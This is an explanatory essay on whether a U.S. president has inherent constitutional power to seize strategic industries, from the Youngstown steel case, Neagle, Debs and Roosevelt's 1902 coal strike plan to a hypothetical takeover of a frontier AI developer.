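# Inherent Presidential Power to Seize Strategic Industries, from the Steel Mills to AI Companies

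## What does it mean to claim inherent power to seize a company?

Inherent power is power that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without authority from an act of Congress. An American president would need such power to order officials to take over an artificial intelligence company if no statute allowed it. Presidents have claimed inherent power over private industry before. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that President Harry Truman could not seize most of the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

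A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run) and the computing power to train the next model. It also employs a small number of researchers whose knowledge is scarce and who can leave for a rival at will, as the former lab engineer jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

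*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that President Donald Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Outright seizure is less likely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it as the most extreme of a range of controls that starts with reporting rules, and treats it as a serious option only after a crisis or after milder controls have failed.

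### The constitutional clauses

The Constitution does not mention a president taking over a business. A lawyer defending a seizure that no statute authorizes has to argue that the Constitution implies the power, usually starting with three clauses of Article II, which creates the presidency.

The Vesting Clause reads "The executive Power shall be vested in a President". The broad reading relies on the absence from Article II of the phrase "herein granted", which Article I uses to describe Congress's legislative powers. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1793 that the president therefore holds the whole executive power, except what the Constitution takes away. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Executive Vesting Clause*, the Supreme Court has mostly accepted that the clause grants something beyond the powers listed after it, and "perhaps" it covers emergency measures like those Abraham Lincoln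 took in the Civil War. A president defending a seizure under the clause would rely heavily on that uncertain emergency power.

In his Youngstown concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson rejected the broad reading of the Vesting Clause. If the clause already conveyed every executive power, he could not see why the framers also listed particular ones, some of them trifling. Hamilton had argued that they listed the main powers out of caution. Even if Hamilton was right, anyone claiming the power to seize a company must still show that doing so is an executive act, and Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court treated it as lawmaking.

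The Commander-in-Chief Clause, in the National Archives transcript, puts the president in command of the army, the navy and any state militias in federal service. The argument for a seizure power is that troops need weapons, weapons come from factories, and a commander who cannot keep the factories running cannot properly command. The same argument would apply to an AI model on which the armed forces had come to depend. The historical record does little to settle the point, because the framers rarely discussed the clause at the Convention or during ratification, according to *Commander in Chief* in Justia's annotated Constitution. Jackson based his objection on the constitutional text, which gives the president command of the forces but, in Article I, makes Congress responsible for raising and supplying them.

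The Take Care Clause obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Justia's *The President as Law Enforcer* explains that this wording assumes other people execute the laws and the president supervises them. A defender of seizure infers a power from this duty, arguing that a president who must carry out Congress's defense programs must be able to stop whatever would wreck them. But the duty requires a law to execute. The Heritage Foundation's *Take Care Clause* reads Youngstown to mean that a president who acts without support in either the Constitution or a statute is closer to making laws than executing them. Jackson also set the clause beside the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law.

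Lawyers tend to plead the three clauses together, as an "aggregate" of powers, since each alone falls short. But the Constitution gives Congress a long list of competing powers. Annenberg Classroom's *Article I, Section 8* reproduces the opening ones, which include the powers to tax and spend for the common defense and to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Congress can also raise armies, maintain a navy, and make the laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and those of every federal officer, including the president. According to the National Archives text, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. An AI developer with customers in every state and a Pentagon contract involves nearly all of these powers. Black thought it beyond question that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use. The dispute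 is over whether a president may take it without Congress.

### Inherent power and power from a statute

Jackson complained that people used "inherent", "implied", "war" and "emergency" powers interchangeably and without fixed meaning. Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, did not care which adjective people used. The distinction that matters in court is the power's source.

Suppose two presidents sign identical orders placing an AI developer under the Secretary of Commerce. One cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers to steer private companies toward defense needs. Its most recent extension ran through September 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. If the act is still in force, judges would ask whether it authorizes a takeover. The other president cites only the Constitution, so judges have no statute to interpret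 and no limits from Congress on how long the takeover lasts, what the owners receive or which companies come next. Jackson stressed that a statute at least lets the people affected look up their rights and duties.

Declaring a national emergency mostly gives the president access to statutory powers. Congress has passed many laws granting powers that the president can use only after declaring an emergency or when the country is at war, and in 1939 the Attorney General counted ninety-nine such grants. The justices in the Youngstown majority disagreed about whether an emergency also enlarges the president's own constitutional power. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the emergency "did not create power". Justice Tom Clark believed that the Constitution itself gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, so long as Congress has not set out a procedure for dealing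 with it.

### Seizure and the milder alternatives

Seizure means that the government takes possession or control of a private business by executive order, with or without compensation. It does not require soldiers, and it can leave managers and staff in their jobs, so long as the managers now answer to a federal official. At an AI developer, that official might decide who may use a model, where copies of the weights go and what the next training run is for. The Cairo Review treats custody, release and final decision rights as the central issues, and says the word "nationalization" can obscure them.

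Under regulation, by contrast, the owner keeps control but has to obey rules, which may be harsh. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department's export-control order of June 12, 2026 caused a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic still owned and ran its business. Such an order can cost a business as much as a short seizure would, but it does not give the government the models' weights.

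Contract pressure is weaker in law, though not always in effect. Like any other large customer, a government department can refuse to buy from a company or insist on terms, and the company can walk away and lose the business. The pressure is no longer just commercial once officials threaten compulsion. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a threat against Anthropic in February 2026, relying on a statute, the Defense Production Act, rather than inherent power.

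The government can also buy a stake in a company. Strada (2025), in *The Shareholder President*, examines the 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that Trump announced in August 2025, and notes that Congress passed no legislation authorizing it. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that the government held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and sees them as bids for control. Buying shares without a statute also raises a legal problem, but a different one from seizure, because the company agrees to the purchase and a seizure doesn't require its consent.

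Condemnation comes closest to seizure. It is the formal process by which the government takes property for public use and pays the owner, whether or not the owner consents, and federal officials need authority from Congress to start it. Under Douglas's reasoning in Youngstown, a president who seized an AI company would need that authority too, even after promising a fair price. Douglas reasoned that a seizure is a taking of property even if it lasts only a week, and that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes. Since only Congress can raise the money, he concluded, only Congress can authorize the taking or make it lawful afterwards by ratifying it.

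Douglas wrote that opinion for himself alone, and the other justices in the majority did not base their votes on it. But Black noted in the Supreme Court's opinion that earlier cases had left it uncertain whether owners could recover compensation when officials took their property unlawfully. An AI company that handed over its weights because a president promised payment might later find that the president had no legal authority to make that promise.

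### Jackson's three categories

Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on what Congress has done about the same subject. He sorted the possible situations into three categories, which he admitted was somewhat over-simplified.

In his first category, the president acts with authorization from Congress, express or implied. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it consists of everything the Constitution gives the president plus everything Congress can delegate. The Selective Service Act of 1948, for example, let the president take immediate possession of a plant whose owner had failed to fill a compulsory order for defense goods. Anyone challenging a seizure under such an act would carry a heavy burden.

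In the second, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on the powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority or where it is unclear which has it. George Washington proclaimed American neutrality in 1793 with no statute on the subject. Congress passed the first neutrality act the next year. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* reports that presidents have based their neutrality proclamations on acts of Congress since then.

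The third category covers a president who acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb," because the president can rely only on the office's own constitutional powers minus any that Congress holds over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. An older example is Little v. Barreme (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of certain ships sailing to French ports, and the president's instructions extended this to ships coming from them. The Court held that the instructions could not make the capture of a ship coming from a French port lawful.

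Jackson's opinion was one of several concurrences and was not binding in 1952, but its standing has grown since. In 2006 Justice Anthony Kennedy, with three colleagues, called it the proper framework for deciding whether executive actions are authorized. The Court used it again in 2015, in a case about passports and the status of Jerusalem, and *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* notes that both judges and scholars often use it.

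### Why silence and opposition matter most

A president who can rely on a statute hardly needs inherent power. Government lawyers might cite it as a backup, but the case will depend on the statute. When Congress has been silent, the president has only inherent power, and the law gives little guidance on its limits. Jackson expected the outcome in such cases to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract theory. Clark thought the president's power should vary with the gravity of the situation. Under either view, a president could win by persuading a court that the danger is real and that Congress has not dealt with it.

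If Congress opposes a seizure, the claim is much harder to defend, because the president must show that the power belongs to the presidency alone, so Congress may not limit it. The Court found one such power in the 2015 passport case, when it held that only the president may recognize foreign states and refused to enforce a statute that interfered with that power. A power to take ownership of an American company is hard to place in the same category, because Article I gives Congress power over commerce, military supply and federal spending.

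Much therefore depends on whether Congress has opposed a seizure or merely said nothing about it, which is seldom easy to tell. Congress can oppose a seizure without passing a law that forbids it. In Little v. Barreme, Chief Justice John Marshall thought that the president might well have had power to order the capture if Congress had passed nothing, but the order failed because a statute allowed some seizures and, by implication, ruled out others. According to Justia, four of the six justices in the Youngstown majority were persuaded more by what Congress had considered and rejected than by Black's broader argument that the president was making law. If a president seized an AI developer, the president's lawyers would say that Congress had never addressed taking over a company for its model weights. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress has legislated repeatedly on when the government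 may commandeer private industry, and that a president who finds those laws too narrow has to ask for a new one.

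## What did In re Neagle and In re Debs allow the president to protect?

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1890s are the main judicial support for a president who acts where Congress has not legislated. *In re Neagle* (1890) arose from the shooting of a man who had attacked a judge, and *In re Debs* (1895) arose from a railroad strike. Government lawyers still cite both to support the protective power, the president's claimed inherent power to protect federal officers, property and functions. The government did not take over a business in either case.

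### The shooting at Lathrop

Sarah Althea Hill claimed that a document made her the wife of William Sharon of Nevada. A federal court held in 1886 that the document was forged. She then married David Terry, a former California judge. Supreme Court justices then also had to travel to hear cases in regional circuit courts. In September 1888, Justice Stephen Field was in San Francisco, reading a further decision against the couple, when Mrs. Terry accused him of taking a bribe. Field ordered the marshal to remove her. Her husband knocked out one of the marshal's teeth and later drew a bowie knife. The court jailed them both for contempt, and they talked openly of killing Field.

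The Attorney General wrote to the marshal in April 1889, urging unusual caution for Field's safety, and in May told him to hire special deputies at five dollars a day. The marshal appointed David Neagle, who had helped disarm Terry, and instructed him to guard Field both in court and on the road. On August 14, Field and Neagle were returning by train from a court session in Los Angeles. At a breakfast stop in Lathrop, Terry came up behind Field and struck him twice in the face. Neagle stood up with his revolver and shouted that he was an officer. Terry moved his hand to his chest, and Neagle, believing he was reaching for a knife, shot him dead.

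California charged Neagle with murder. A federal court freed him on habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge decides whether a detention is lawful, and the county sheriff appealed. The habeas statute covered a prisoner held for an act done "in pursuance of a law of the United States", but no act of Congress expressly required marshals to guard traveling justices. The federal prosecutor in San Francisco had written that the marshal did not think he had authority to guard the judges away from the courthouse.

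Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the majority, read "law" broadly to include "any obligation fairly and properly inferrible from" the Constitution and any duty that followed from the general scope of a marshal's job. He found the obligation to protect Field mainly in the Take Care Clause. He used examples to argue that the president's duty went beyond the express terms of statutes and treaties to include duties "growing out of the Constitution itself". A president could post soldiers or marshals to guard the mail where robbers threatened it. The Court had upheld federal agents' seizure of timber that trespassers cut on public land, although it found no statute authorizing the seizure. The Attorney General could sue to cancel a land grant obtained by fraud without specific instructions from Congress.

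Miller also relied on a statute. Congress had given marshals the same powers in executing federal law that sheriffs had in executing state law, and California required its sheriffs to keep the peace. In Miller's view, this "positive law" both justified what Neagle did and made it his duty. This second ground for the decision weakens Neagle as a precedent for inherent power, because it came from Congress.

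Justice Lucius Lamar dissented, joined by Chief Justice Melville Fuller. They accepted that the Constitution contains implied powers and that the federal government could protect its officers, but they thought the Necessary and Proper Clause left it to Congress to provide that protection. Congress had already told marshals to protect election supervisors and could have done the same for judges. Lamar agreed that Neagle, like any bystander, had a right and even a duty to defend Field, but he would have had Neagle argue this in a California court. Black reasoned in much the same way about Congress's role in the 1952 steel mills case.

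In a related objection quoted in *Can President Trump Use the Military to Protect ICE Personnel from Attack* (Fishman 2026), the law professor Christopher Mirasola (2023) argues that Miller used the Take Care Clause to attribute to the president powers that belong to the government as a whole. The objection has force because Miller is most persuasive on why the United States must be able to protect its judges, which Lamar did not dispute. He says much less about why the president may do it alone.

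### The Pullman strike

In May 1894 many workers at the Pullman Palace Car Company, which supplied the railroads with sleeping cars, went on strike. The American Railway Union, under Eugene Debs, supported them by boycotting Pullman cars. Trains that carried the sleeping cars also carried the mail, so the boycott stopped both. The government's complaint named twenty-two railroads running into Chicago and described crowds that derailed trains, locked switches and assaulted railroad workers.

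On July 2 the government asked a federal court in Chicago for an injunction ordering Debs, the other union officers and anyone acting with them to stop obstructing the railroads. The court granted it the same day. It later found that Debs and the other officers had disobeyed and sentenced them to between three and six months in jail. They asked the Supreme Court to release them, arguing that the lower court had no power to issue the injunction.

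The justices unanimously refused. Justice David Brewer reasoned that Congress has constitutional power over interstate commerce and the mails, and had used both powers in a series of railroad statutes and in the laws that set up the postal system. He concluded that the national government could prevent "any unlawful and forcible interference" with commerce or the mails. He added that the "strong arm of the national government" could "brush away all obstructions", and that in an emergency the army and the militia could compel obedience to the law.

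Those lines explain why later presidents liked Debs, and why Truman's lawyers cited it in the steel case. But Brewer had to decide whether a court could issue an injunction, and he mentioned force to show that the government also had a gentler option. He praised the government for letting judges decide who was right instead of using "the club of the policeman and the bayonet of the soldier", although federal troops had also gone to Chicago. The Court was not asked whether sending them was lawful, so its decision did not depend on Brewer's remarks about the army. He also wrote mostly of "the national government" and seldom of the president. Stephen Vladeck, another law professor whom Fishman quotes, finds the opinion vague about where the president's own power came from.

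In Debs, the executive branch did not take over the railroads. The injunction protected their owners, and one of its clauses forbade any conspiracy to restrain the companies' "free and unhindered control and handling of interstate commerce". Yet the government had closer ties to these companies than it has to most businesses. They carried the mail under contract, federal statutes made their lines post roads, and many had a legal duty to carry troops on demand. Receivers were running two of the railroads, but courts had appointed them, not the president.

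### Monaghan's account of the protective power

Henry Monaghan of Columbia Law School published the leading academic defense of the protective power in 1993. In the passages that Fishman reproduces, he argued that the president has the power to use force to enforce federal law when the normal civil process has broken down. He argued that the president also has the power to protect the government's "personnel, property, and instrumentalities", where instrumentalities are the means by which the government does its own work. He thought that under this theory Neagle could be defended and Debs "at least understood".

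The power Monaghan describes does not depend on immediate danger, although he thought cases of immediate danger illustrated it most clearly. It includes routine acts, such as making contracts and suing to protect federal property. His examples of a proper response to a direct threat were the protection of Field, lawsuits over the government's contracts and property, and Lincoln's defensive moves before the Civil War began.

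He saw that critics would ask what kept this from becoming a general emergency power, and he answered that it covers only the personnel, property and instrumentalities of the United States. He offered the theory only as a reply to the separation-of-powers objection that a president needs permission from Congress. An owner whose company the government had taken could still object under the Fifth Amendment.

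The executive branch describes the power more loosely. In 1971 William Rehnquist, the future chief justice, headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions guide the executive branch. He wrote that the president had inherent authority to use troops to protect "federal property and federal functions". Almost anything the government does could count as a function. The difference between "instrumentalities" and "functions" matters a good deal when a private company is involved.

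### Trump v. Illinois

The protective power came before the Supreme Court again in 2025. On October 4, after protests against immigration enforcement around Chicago had at times become violent, President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect federal personnel and property. He called up members of the Texas Guard the next day. Trump relied on a statute that allows a call-up when a president cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces". A district judge blocked the plan. An appeals court let the Guard remain in federal service but not deploy, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the judge's order while the case continued.

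The Supreme Court denied that request on December 23 in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), an unsigned order backed by five justices. They concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, so the president had to be unable to execute the laws even with soldiers. They thought this condition made sense only where soldiers could lawfully execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use them that way unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it, and Trump had not invoked a statute that did.

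Trump's lawyers instead claimed inherent authority to protect federal personnel and property with troops. They added, as the executive branch has long maintained, that such protection is not "executing the laws", so the Posse Comitatus Act does not forbid it. The five justices reasoned that if protection is not execution of the laws, it is hard to see how a statute about executing the laws could authorize a call-up for protection. They could therefore rule against Trump without deciding whether he had the inherent power.

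Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on the narrower ground that Trump had not yet determined that he was unable to execute the laws with the military. He worried that under the majority's broader reasoning, the president presumably could not call up the Guard under this statute even if a mob threatened a federal courthouse and the regular military could not get there in time. Kavanaugh also noted that the Court's order did not disturb the president's "long-asserted" authority to protect federal personnel and property with regular troops, and might lead presidents to use them more.

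Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, treated the inherent power as real. He cited Neagle for inherent authority to protect federal judges and Debs for inherent authority to protect the routes of commerce and mail, and asked why that authority was not enough. He also found it puzzling that the Posse Comitatus Act might limit that authority, though he was not ready to give "a definite view" on the questions the majority had raised. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting separately, would have suspended the judge's order based on the arguments the parties had preserved and left for another case "[w]hat, if any, inherent Article II power" the president has to deploy the Guard for protection.

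Alito believed that the majority had recognized the protective power. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once ran the OLC, disagrees in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* (2025). The wording of the order supports him, because the five justices attributed the claim to the government and never adopted it. Goldsmith writes that presidents have long used the power but that its basis in Article II and the case law is uncertain. He finds it hard to predict what the Court would do if a president sent regular troops on Article II authority alone. He thinks a president would have a stronger legal basis under the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops against various obstructions of federal law.

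Others doubt that the power exists. Lawfare points out that the administration called it "well established" but cited only two cases for it, Neagle and Debs. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* finds the government's position contradictory, because if protecting federal property is not executing the laws, the power cannot come from the Take Care Clause, which concerns executing them. After the order, Trump said he would withdraw the federalized Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he promised to come back. Fishman, who writes for a group that favors lower immigration, reads Neagle and Debs as recognizing the power, but in March 2026 still treated it as an open question whether the current majority agrees.

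### From protection to possession

Even if the protective power exists and is as broad as Monaghan thought, a president who wanted to use it to take over a company would first have to identify something federal that needed protection. The company itself does not qualify, even if it has a government contract, because it belongs to its shareholders and its staff are not federal officers. In Debs, Brewer treated the mail as federal property, but not the trains. He relied on an older case holding that a carriage with mail on board was "laden with the property of the United States", which meant that the load was federal property but the carriage still belonged to its owner. Federal data on an AI developer's servers would be like the mail, but model weights that the Pentagon only used under license would still belong to the developer.

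To rely on these cases, the president would also need a threat like the ones in them. Terry used his fists, the strikers' supporters wrecked trains, and Brewer's rule was about interference that was both unlawful and forcible. A company that refuses a contract, or withdraws a product it has no duty to supply, uses no force and usually breaks no law. Brewer noted that the government had not challenged the right of any number of workers to quit. It is hard to see why a company's refusal to sell should count as an obstruction if a worker's refusal to work does not. But if a developer's employees sabotaged a system that soldiers were using, the president could plausibly claim a power to stop them.

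Stopping them still would not require taking over the company. Neagle's job was to keep Field alive, and the Chicago injunction cleared the tracks for the railroads' owners. The timber agents came closest to a seizure, but they were recovering timber that trespassers had cut from the government's own land. A court that accepted the protective power might let soldiers occupy a private data center for a few days to repel an attack on federal equipment inside. It would have no reason to let them choose the company's customers or direct its next training run, because neither would help repel the attack.

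A president's lawyer would reply that this reads the cases too narrowly, because Miller spoke of obligations inferred from the Constitution and the OLC speaks of functions. National defense is a federal function, and if the armed forces cannot do without a company's product, the lawyer could argue that taking over the company protects that function. This is probably the best argument for seizure that the two cases offer, but it would apply equally to steel mills, power stations and farms. It would turn the protective power into the general emergency power that Monaghan said it was not. Even Alito, who took the broadest view of the power in 2025, was defending the use of troops to protect federal officers and government property.

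Laws passed by Congress are a further obstacle. In Neagle, Congress had passed no law against guarding judges, and in Debs the government was defending a system of commerce and mail that Congress had built. Just Security argues, relying on Youngstown, that Congress can pass laws within its own authority that limit even a real constitutional power of the president. Alito's dissent suggests that he would resist that conclusion when the president is protecting federal officers. It would be harder to resist when the president seizes a company, because Congress has passed laws on when the government may take over private plants.

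## Did Theodore Roosevelt's theory of the presidency justify seizing the coal mines?

The railroads had stayed with their owners in Debs. Seven years later, President Theodore Roosevelt planned to have the army seize Pennsylvania's coal mines and run them. He never gave the order, but he later defended the plan with his stewardship theory, which holds that a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the Constitution or a law forbids it.

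### The strike of 1902

Anthracite is a hard coal that burns cleaner than soft coal, and around 1900 it was the main heating fuel in many eastern cities. The mines lay close together in five Pennsylvania counties, and a few large owners, railroads and bankers controlled them. On May 12, 1902, the mworkers went on strike for a 20 percent raise, a workday of eight hours instead of ten, and recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers. Grossman, in *The Coal Strike of 1902*, puts the number of strikers at 147,000. The owners refused to negotiate.

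By early September, dealers were charging four times the normal price for the coal that was left, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Coal Strike That Defined Theodore Roosevelt’s Presidency*. Public schools warned that they might have to close after Thanksgiving, and people in Chicago tore up wooden paving to burn.

Attorney General Philander Knox told Roosevelt repeatedly that he had no right to intervene. Roosevelt seems to have agreed. On September 27 he wrote to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge that, as far as he could find out, there was "literally nothing" the national government had power to do. In another letter about the strike, printed in Scribner's Magazine (1920), he complained that people wanted him to seize the mines by eminent domain, or to protect public health, or to appoint a receiver to run the business temporarily for those with a claim to it. He called such ideas "wholly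 impossible".

On October 3 Roosevelt met the owners and the union's president, John Mitchell, in Washington. He claimed no right to intervene and appealed to their patriotism. Mitchell was willing to let a commission settle the dispute if Roosevelt chose its members. The owners refused to deal with Mitchell and told the president to protect the men who wanted to work. Pennsylvania's governor then sent the entire state National Guard to the coalfields. The miners stayed on strike, and the owners could not produce the coal they had promised.

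### The plan to take the mines

Roosevelt's plan, as he described it in his 1913 autobiography, began with the governor asking for federal help in keeping order. Roosevelt would then send in the regular army under John Schofield, a retired general. Livingston (2013), in *Theodore Roosevelt, a Civil War general, and the battle for labor peace*, gives Schofield's restraint in earlier strikes as one reason Roosevelt chose him. The soldiers would stop strikers from interfering with anyone who wanted to work. Schofield would also "dispossess the operators" and run the mines as a receiver until a commission reported and Roosevelt issued further orders.

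A receiver normally answers to a judge, as those in Debs did, but Schofield would have answered only to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to act in a purely military capacity, "paying no heed to any authority, judicial or otherwise, except mine", which meant ignoring any court order to return the mines.

By Roosevelt's account, only Schofield knew exactly what the plan was. Senator Matthew Quay of Pennsylvania promised to get the governor's request whenever Roosevelt wanted it, without asking what would follow. Two cabinet members, probably Knox and Secretary of War Elihu Root, knew that some plan existed, as did former president Grover Cleveland and the other men Roosevelt wanted on the commission. Grossman reports that Roosevelt told Knox and Root that strong action might be an "evil precedent", but that he would risk impeachment rather than expose the country to chaos. Smithsonian magazine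 adds that he let a rumor spread that he meant to take over the mines. He may have wanted the owners to hear the threat even though he hid the details.

None of this supplied a legal basis. Knox had advised that Roosevelt could not intervene at all, which ruled out a seizure. Roosevelt had at least considered statutes that might bear on the use of troops. In his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Joseph Bucklin Bishop* (1902), written on October 9, he noted that in 1878 Congress had repealed a law left over from Reconstruction, and he discussed sending soldiers to Pennsylvania.

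The governor's request would have solved only part of the problem. Article IV of the Constitution requires the United States to protect a state against "domestic Violence" when its legislature asks, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet. That would support posting soldiers at the mines, but it is much harder to read as permission to run them, because the owners' refusal to negotiate was not violence. Neagle and Debs would not have helped much either, because the mines were not federal property and did no federal work.

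### Morgan's settlement

Root, a former corporate lawyer, thought the banker J. P. Morgan could persuade the owners. Morgan controlled the most important railroads in Pennsylvania, and those railroads controlled the coalfields. On October 11 the two men spent five hours on Morgan's yacht drafting a proposal under which each company and its own employees would take their differences to a commission. This would let the owners accept arbitration without dealing with the union.

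The mine owners agreed to a commission but insisted on choosing the kinds of people who would serve, and they refused to include a representative of labor. Roosevelt gave the place meant for an "eminent sociologist" to the head of the railway conductors' union, and the owners did not object. The strike ended on October 23, after 163 days. The following March, the commission gave most of the miners a 10 percent raise and a nine-hour day, but it did not require the owners to recognize the union.

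Livingston suggests that the threat of seizure moved both sides to accept arbitration. It may have, but the owners also faced public anger and pressure from Morgan, which Grossman emphasizes. Because Roosevelt never seized the mines, the owners had nothing to sue over, and no court ruled on the plan.

A year later, Judge George Gray, who sat on the commission, praised Roosevelt for acting promptly and courageously. But he thought Roosevelt had been "without legal or constitutional power to interfere" and had succeeded by bringing public opinion to bear on the parties. Roosevelt reprinted Gray's opinion in his autobiography, a few pages from his claim that he would have taken the mines without hesitation.

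### What would limit a steward?

In *On the Source of Executive Power*, Roosevelt and his successor, William Howard Taft, set out opposing views of the presidency. Roosevelt called every executive officer a "steward of the people", bound to do all he could for them. He believed a president had the right and duty to do what the nation urgently required, even without specific authorization, "unless such action was forbidden by the Constitution or by the laws". He counted Andrew Jackson and Abraham Lincoln as presidents of this kind, and James Buchanan and Taft as the opposite kind.

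Roosevelt offered the coal strike as one of the best illustrations of his theory, but he published the theory eleven years after the strike, and it does not fit what he said at the time. In 1902 he called his own action an evil precedent, which a president who believes he has a legal right to act does not usually do. He then sounded more like Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1810 that an officer may sometimes have to go beyond the law to save the country, and must then let the country judge him. Jefferson's view leaves the law as it was, while Roosevelt's later theory makes the emergency action lawful, so the next president can cite it.

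In principle, one limit on the theory is the Constitution, including the Fifth Amendment's protection of property. When a leading Republican objected on that ground, Roosevelt took him by the shoulder and almost shouted that "the Constitution was made for the people", according to Smithsonian magazine. A defender could argue more carefully that a receiver manages a business for its owners rather than taking it from them. But the mine owners would have lost control without a hearing, and on Douglas's reasoning in Youngstown that would have been a taking. The plan was therefore doubtful even under Roosevelt's own theory.

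The other limit is that a steward must obey a statute that forbids a seizure. Under the theory, the president therefore has broad power in Jackson's second category and, in principle, none in his third. How far that limit constrains the president depends on how explicit the statute must be. Applying the theory to the coal strike, Roosevelt wrote that the Constitution or the laws had to "explicitly forbid" the action. Under that version, the president would still have a seizure power that Congress had considered and refused to grant, as it had before Truman's seizure. Congress would also struggle to enact an explicit prohibition, because the president could veto it and an override requires two-thirds of each house.

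Roosevelt did not always accept Congress's limits on his power. When members of Congress claimed they could forbid him to take advice from unpaid commissions of experts, he denied that they had that right and kept the commissions going. The dispute was over advice, not property, but it suggests that a president who sees himself as a steward may also want to decide which of Congress's prohibitions are valid.

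Someone must also be able to enforce the limits. Roosevelt had told Schofield to disregard judges, and he later wrote that impeachment would have been the only effective remedy against him, which his enemies "would not have ventured to try". He was probably right that they wouldn't have, since few people would have defended the mine owners in a freezing winter. In 1952, a government lawyer described the limits on a president in similar terms in the district court, and this hurt Truman.

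### Taft's reply

Taft answered in *Our Chief Magistrate and His Powers* (1916), three years after he left the White House. He thought that a president has only the powers that can be "fairly and reasonably traced to some specific grant" in the Constitution or an act of Congress, and whatever that grant properly implies. He rejected the idea that a president has an "undefined residuum of power" to do what seems to be in the public interest, and denied that Neagle had recognized one. He also warned that Roosevelt's doctrine could do lasting injustice to private rights, and mocked the idea of the president as a "Universal Providence" who sets all things right.

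Taft has the better reading of Neagle, because Justice Miller traced the duty to guard Justice Field to a constitutional clause and a statute rather than to the public interest. Under Taft's test, the coal plan would have been unlawful unless Roosevelt could name a grant of power that covered running a mine.

Yet Taft's theory still left the president with considerable power. In *The Powers of the President*, Taft accepted that a president could use the army to enforce the law, as Cleveland had in the Debs strike. He also accepted implied powers, and the phrase "justly implied" can be read broadly. A determined lawyer could try to justify a mine seizure under the Commander-in-Chief Clause, but would have to explain how the seizure followed from commanding the army, which Roosevelt's theory would not require.

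Taft himself used that elasticity as chief justice in *Myers v. United States* (1926). The Wilson administration had removed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The Constitution does not mention removing officers other than by impeachment. Taft nevertheless held, for six of the nine justices, that the president could remove an official like Myers alone and that the statute was unconstitutional. He wrote that Article II grants the executive power in general terms, "strengthened by specific terms where emphasis was regarded as appropriate". That is close to Hamilton's broad reading of the Vesting Clause, and awkward given Taft's earlier insistence on specific grants.

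Myers goes beyond Roosevelt's theory in one respect, because it protects a presidential power from an act of Congress, while Roosevelt's steward is supposed to yield to Congress. But it does not restore the undefined residuum of power. Taft based the removal power on a decision by the First Congress in 1789 and on the president's duty to execute the laws, which requires subordinates he can trust. His reasoning concerned the president's control over people inside the executive branch, who do not include the owners of a coal mine.

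### Midwest Oil and the narrower claim

Roosevelt noted that the courts had always upheld his administration whenever its acts were challenged. His examples involved public coal lands, navigable streams and Indian lands, where the federal government already had some authority. The leading decision on this sort of presidential action, *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), also concerned public land, and it reviewed an action by President Taft.

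An 1897 statute let private citizens claim federal land that contained oil. By 1909 they were claiming it so fast that officials expected the government would have to buy back oil it had practically given away, to supply the navy. That September, Taft withdrew about three million acres in California and Wyoming from further claims. No statute clearly authorized the withdrawal, and he asked Congress for one. Congress gave presidents the power in 1910 but took no position on earlier withdrawals. Prospectors had claimed some of the Wyoming land despite Taft's order, and the government sued to get it back.

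The government won by five votes to three. Justice Joseph Lamar, writing for the majority, declined to decide whether a president could have made such a withdrawal if the question were new. He relied instead on past practice. Over about eighty years, presidents had issued at least 252 orders, without a statute, setting aside public land for Indian reservations, military posts and bird refuges. Congress knew about the orders and had never repudiated the practice. Lamar denied that a president can create a power just by using it, but he thought that a long practice which Congress knew of and accepted raised a presumption that Congress had consented.

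Justice William Day, in dissent, argued that Congress had opened the land by statute and that a president who closed it was suspending the law. Lamar's answer relied heavily on the government's ownership of the land. He compared the land laws to an owner's rules for disposing of property, with the executive as the agent in charge. If an owner knows that an agent has done the same thing hundreds of times and never objects, the owner has probably agreed to it.

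In a footnote to his 1952 Youngstown concurrence, Justice Jackson contrasted Taft's 1909 order with Taft's book and remarked that "President Taft cancels out Professor Taft". The joke is a little unfair. If Congress had consented by its silence, as Lamar presumed, Taft's order rested on a kind of grant, and he had asked Congress for a better one.

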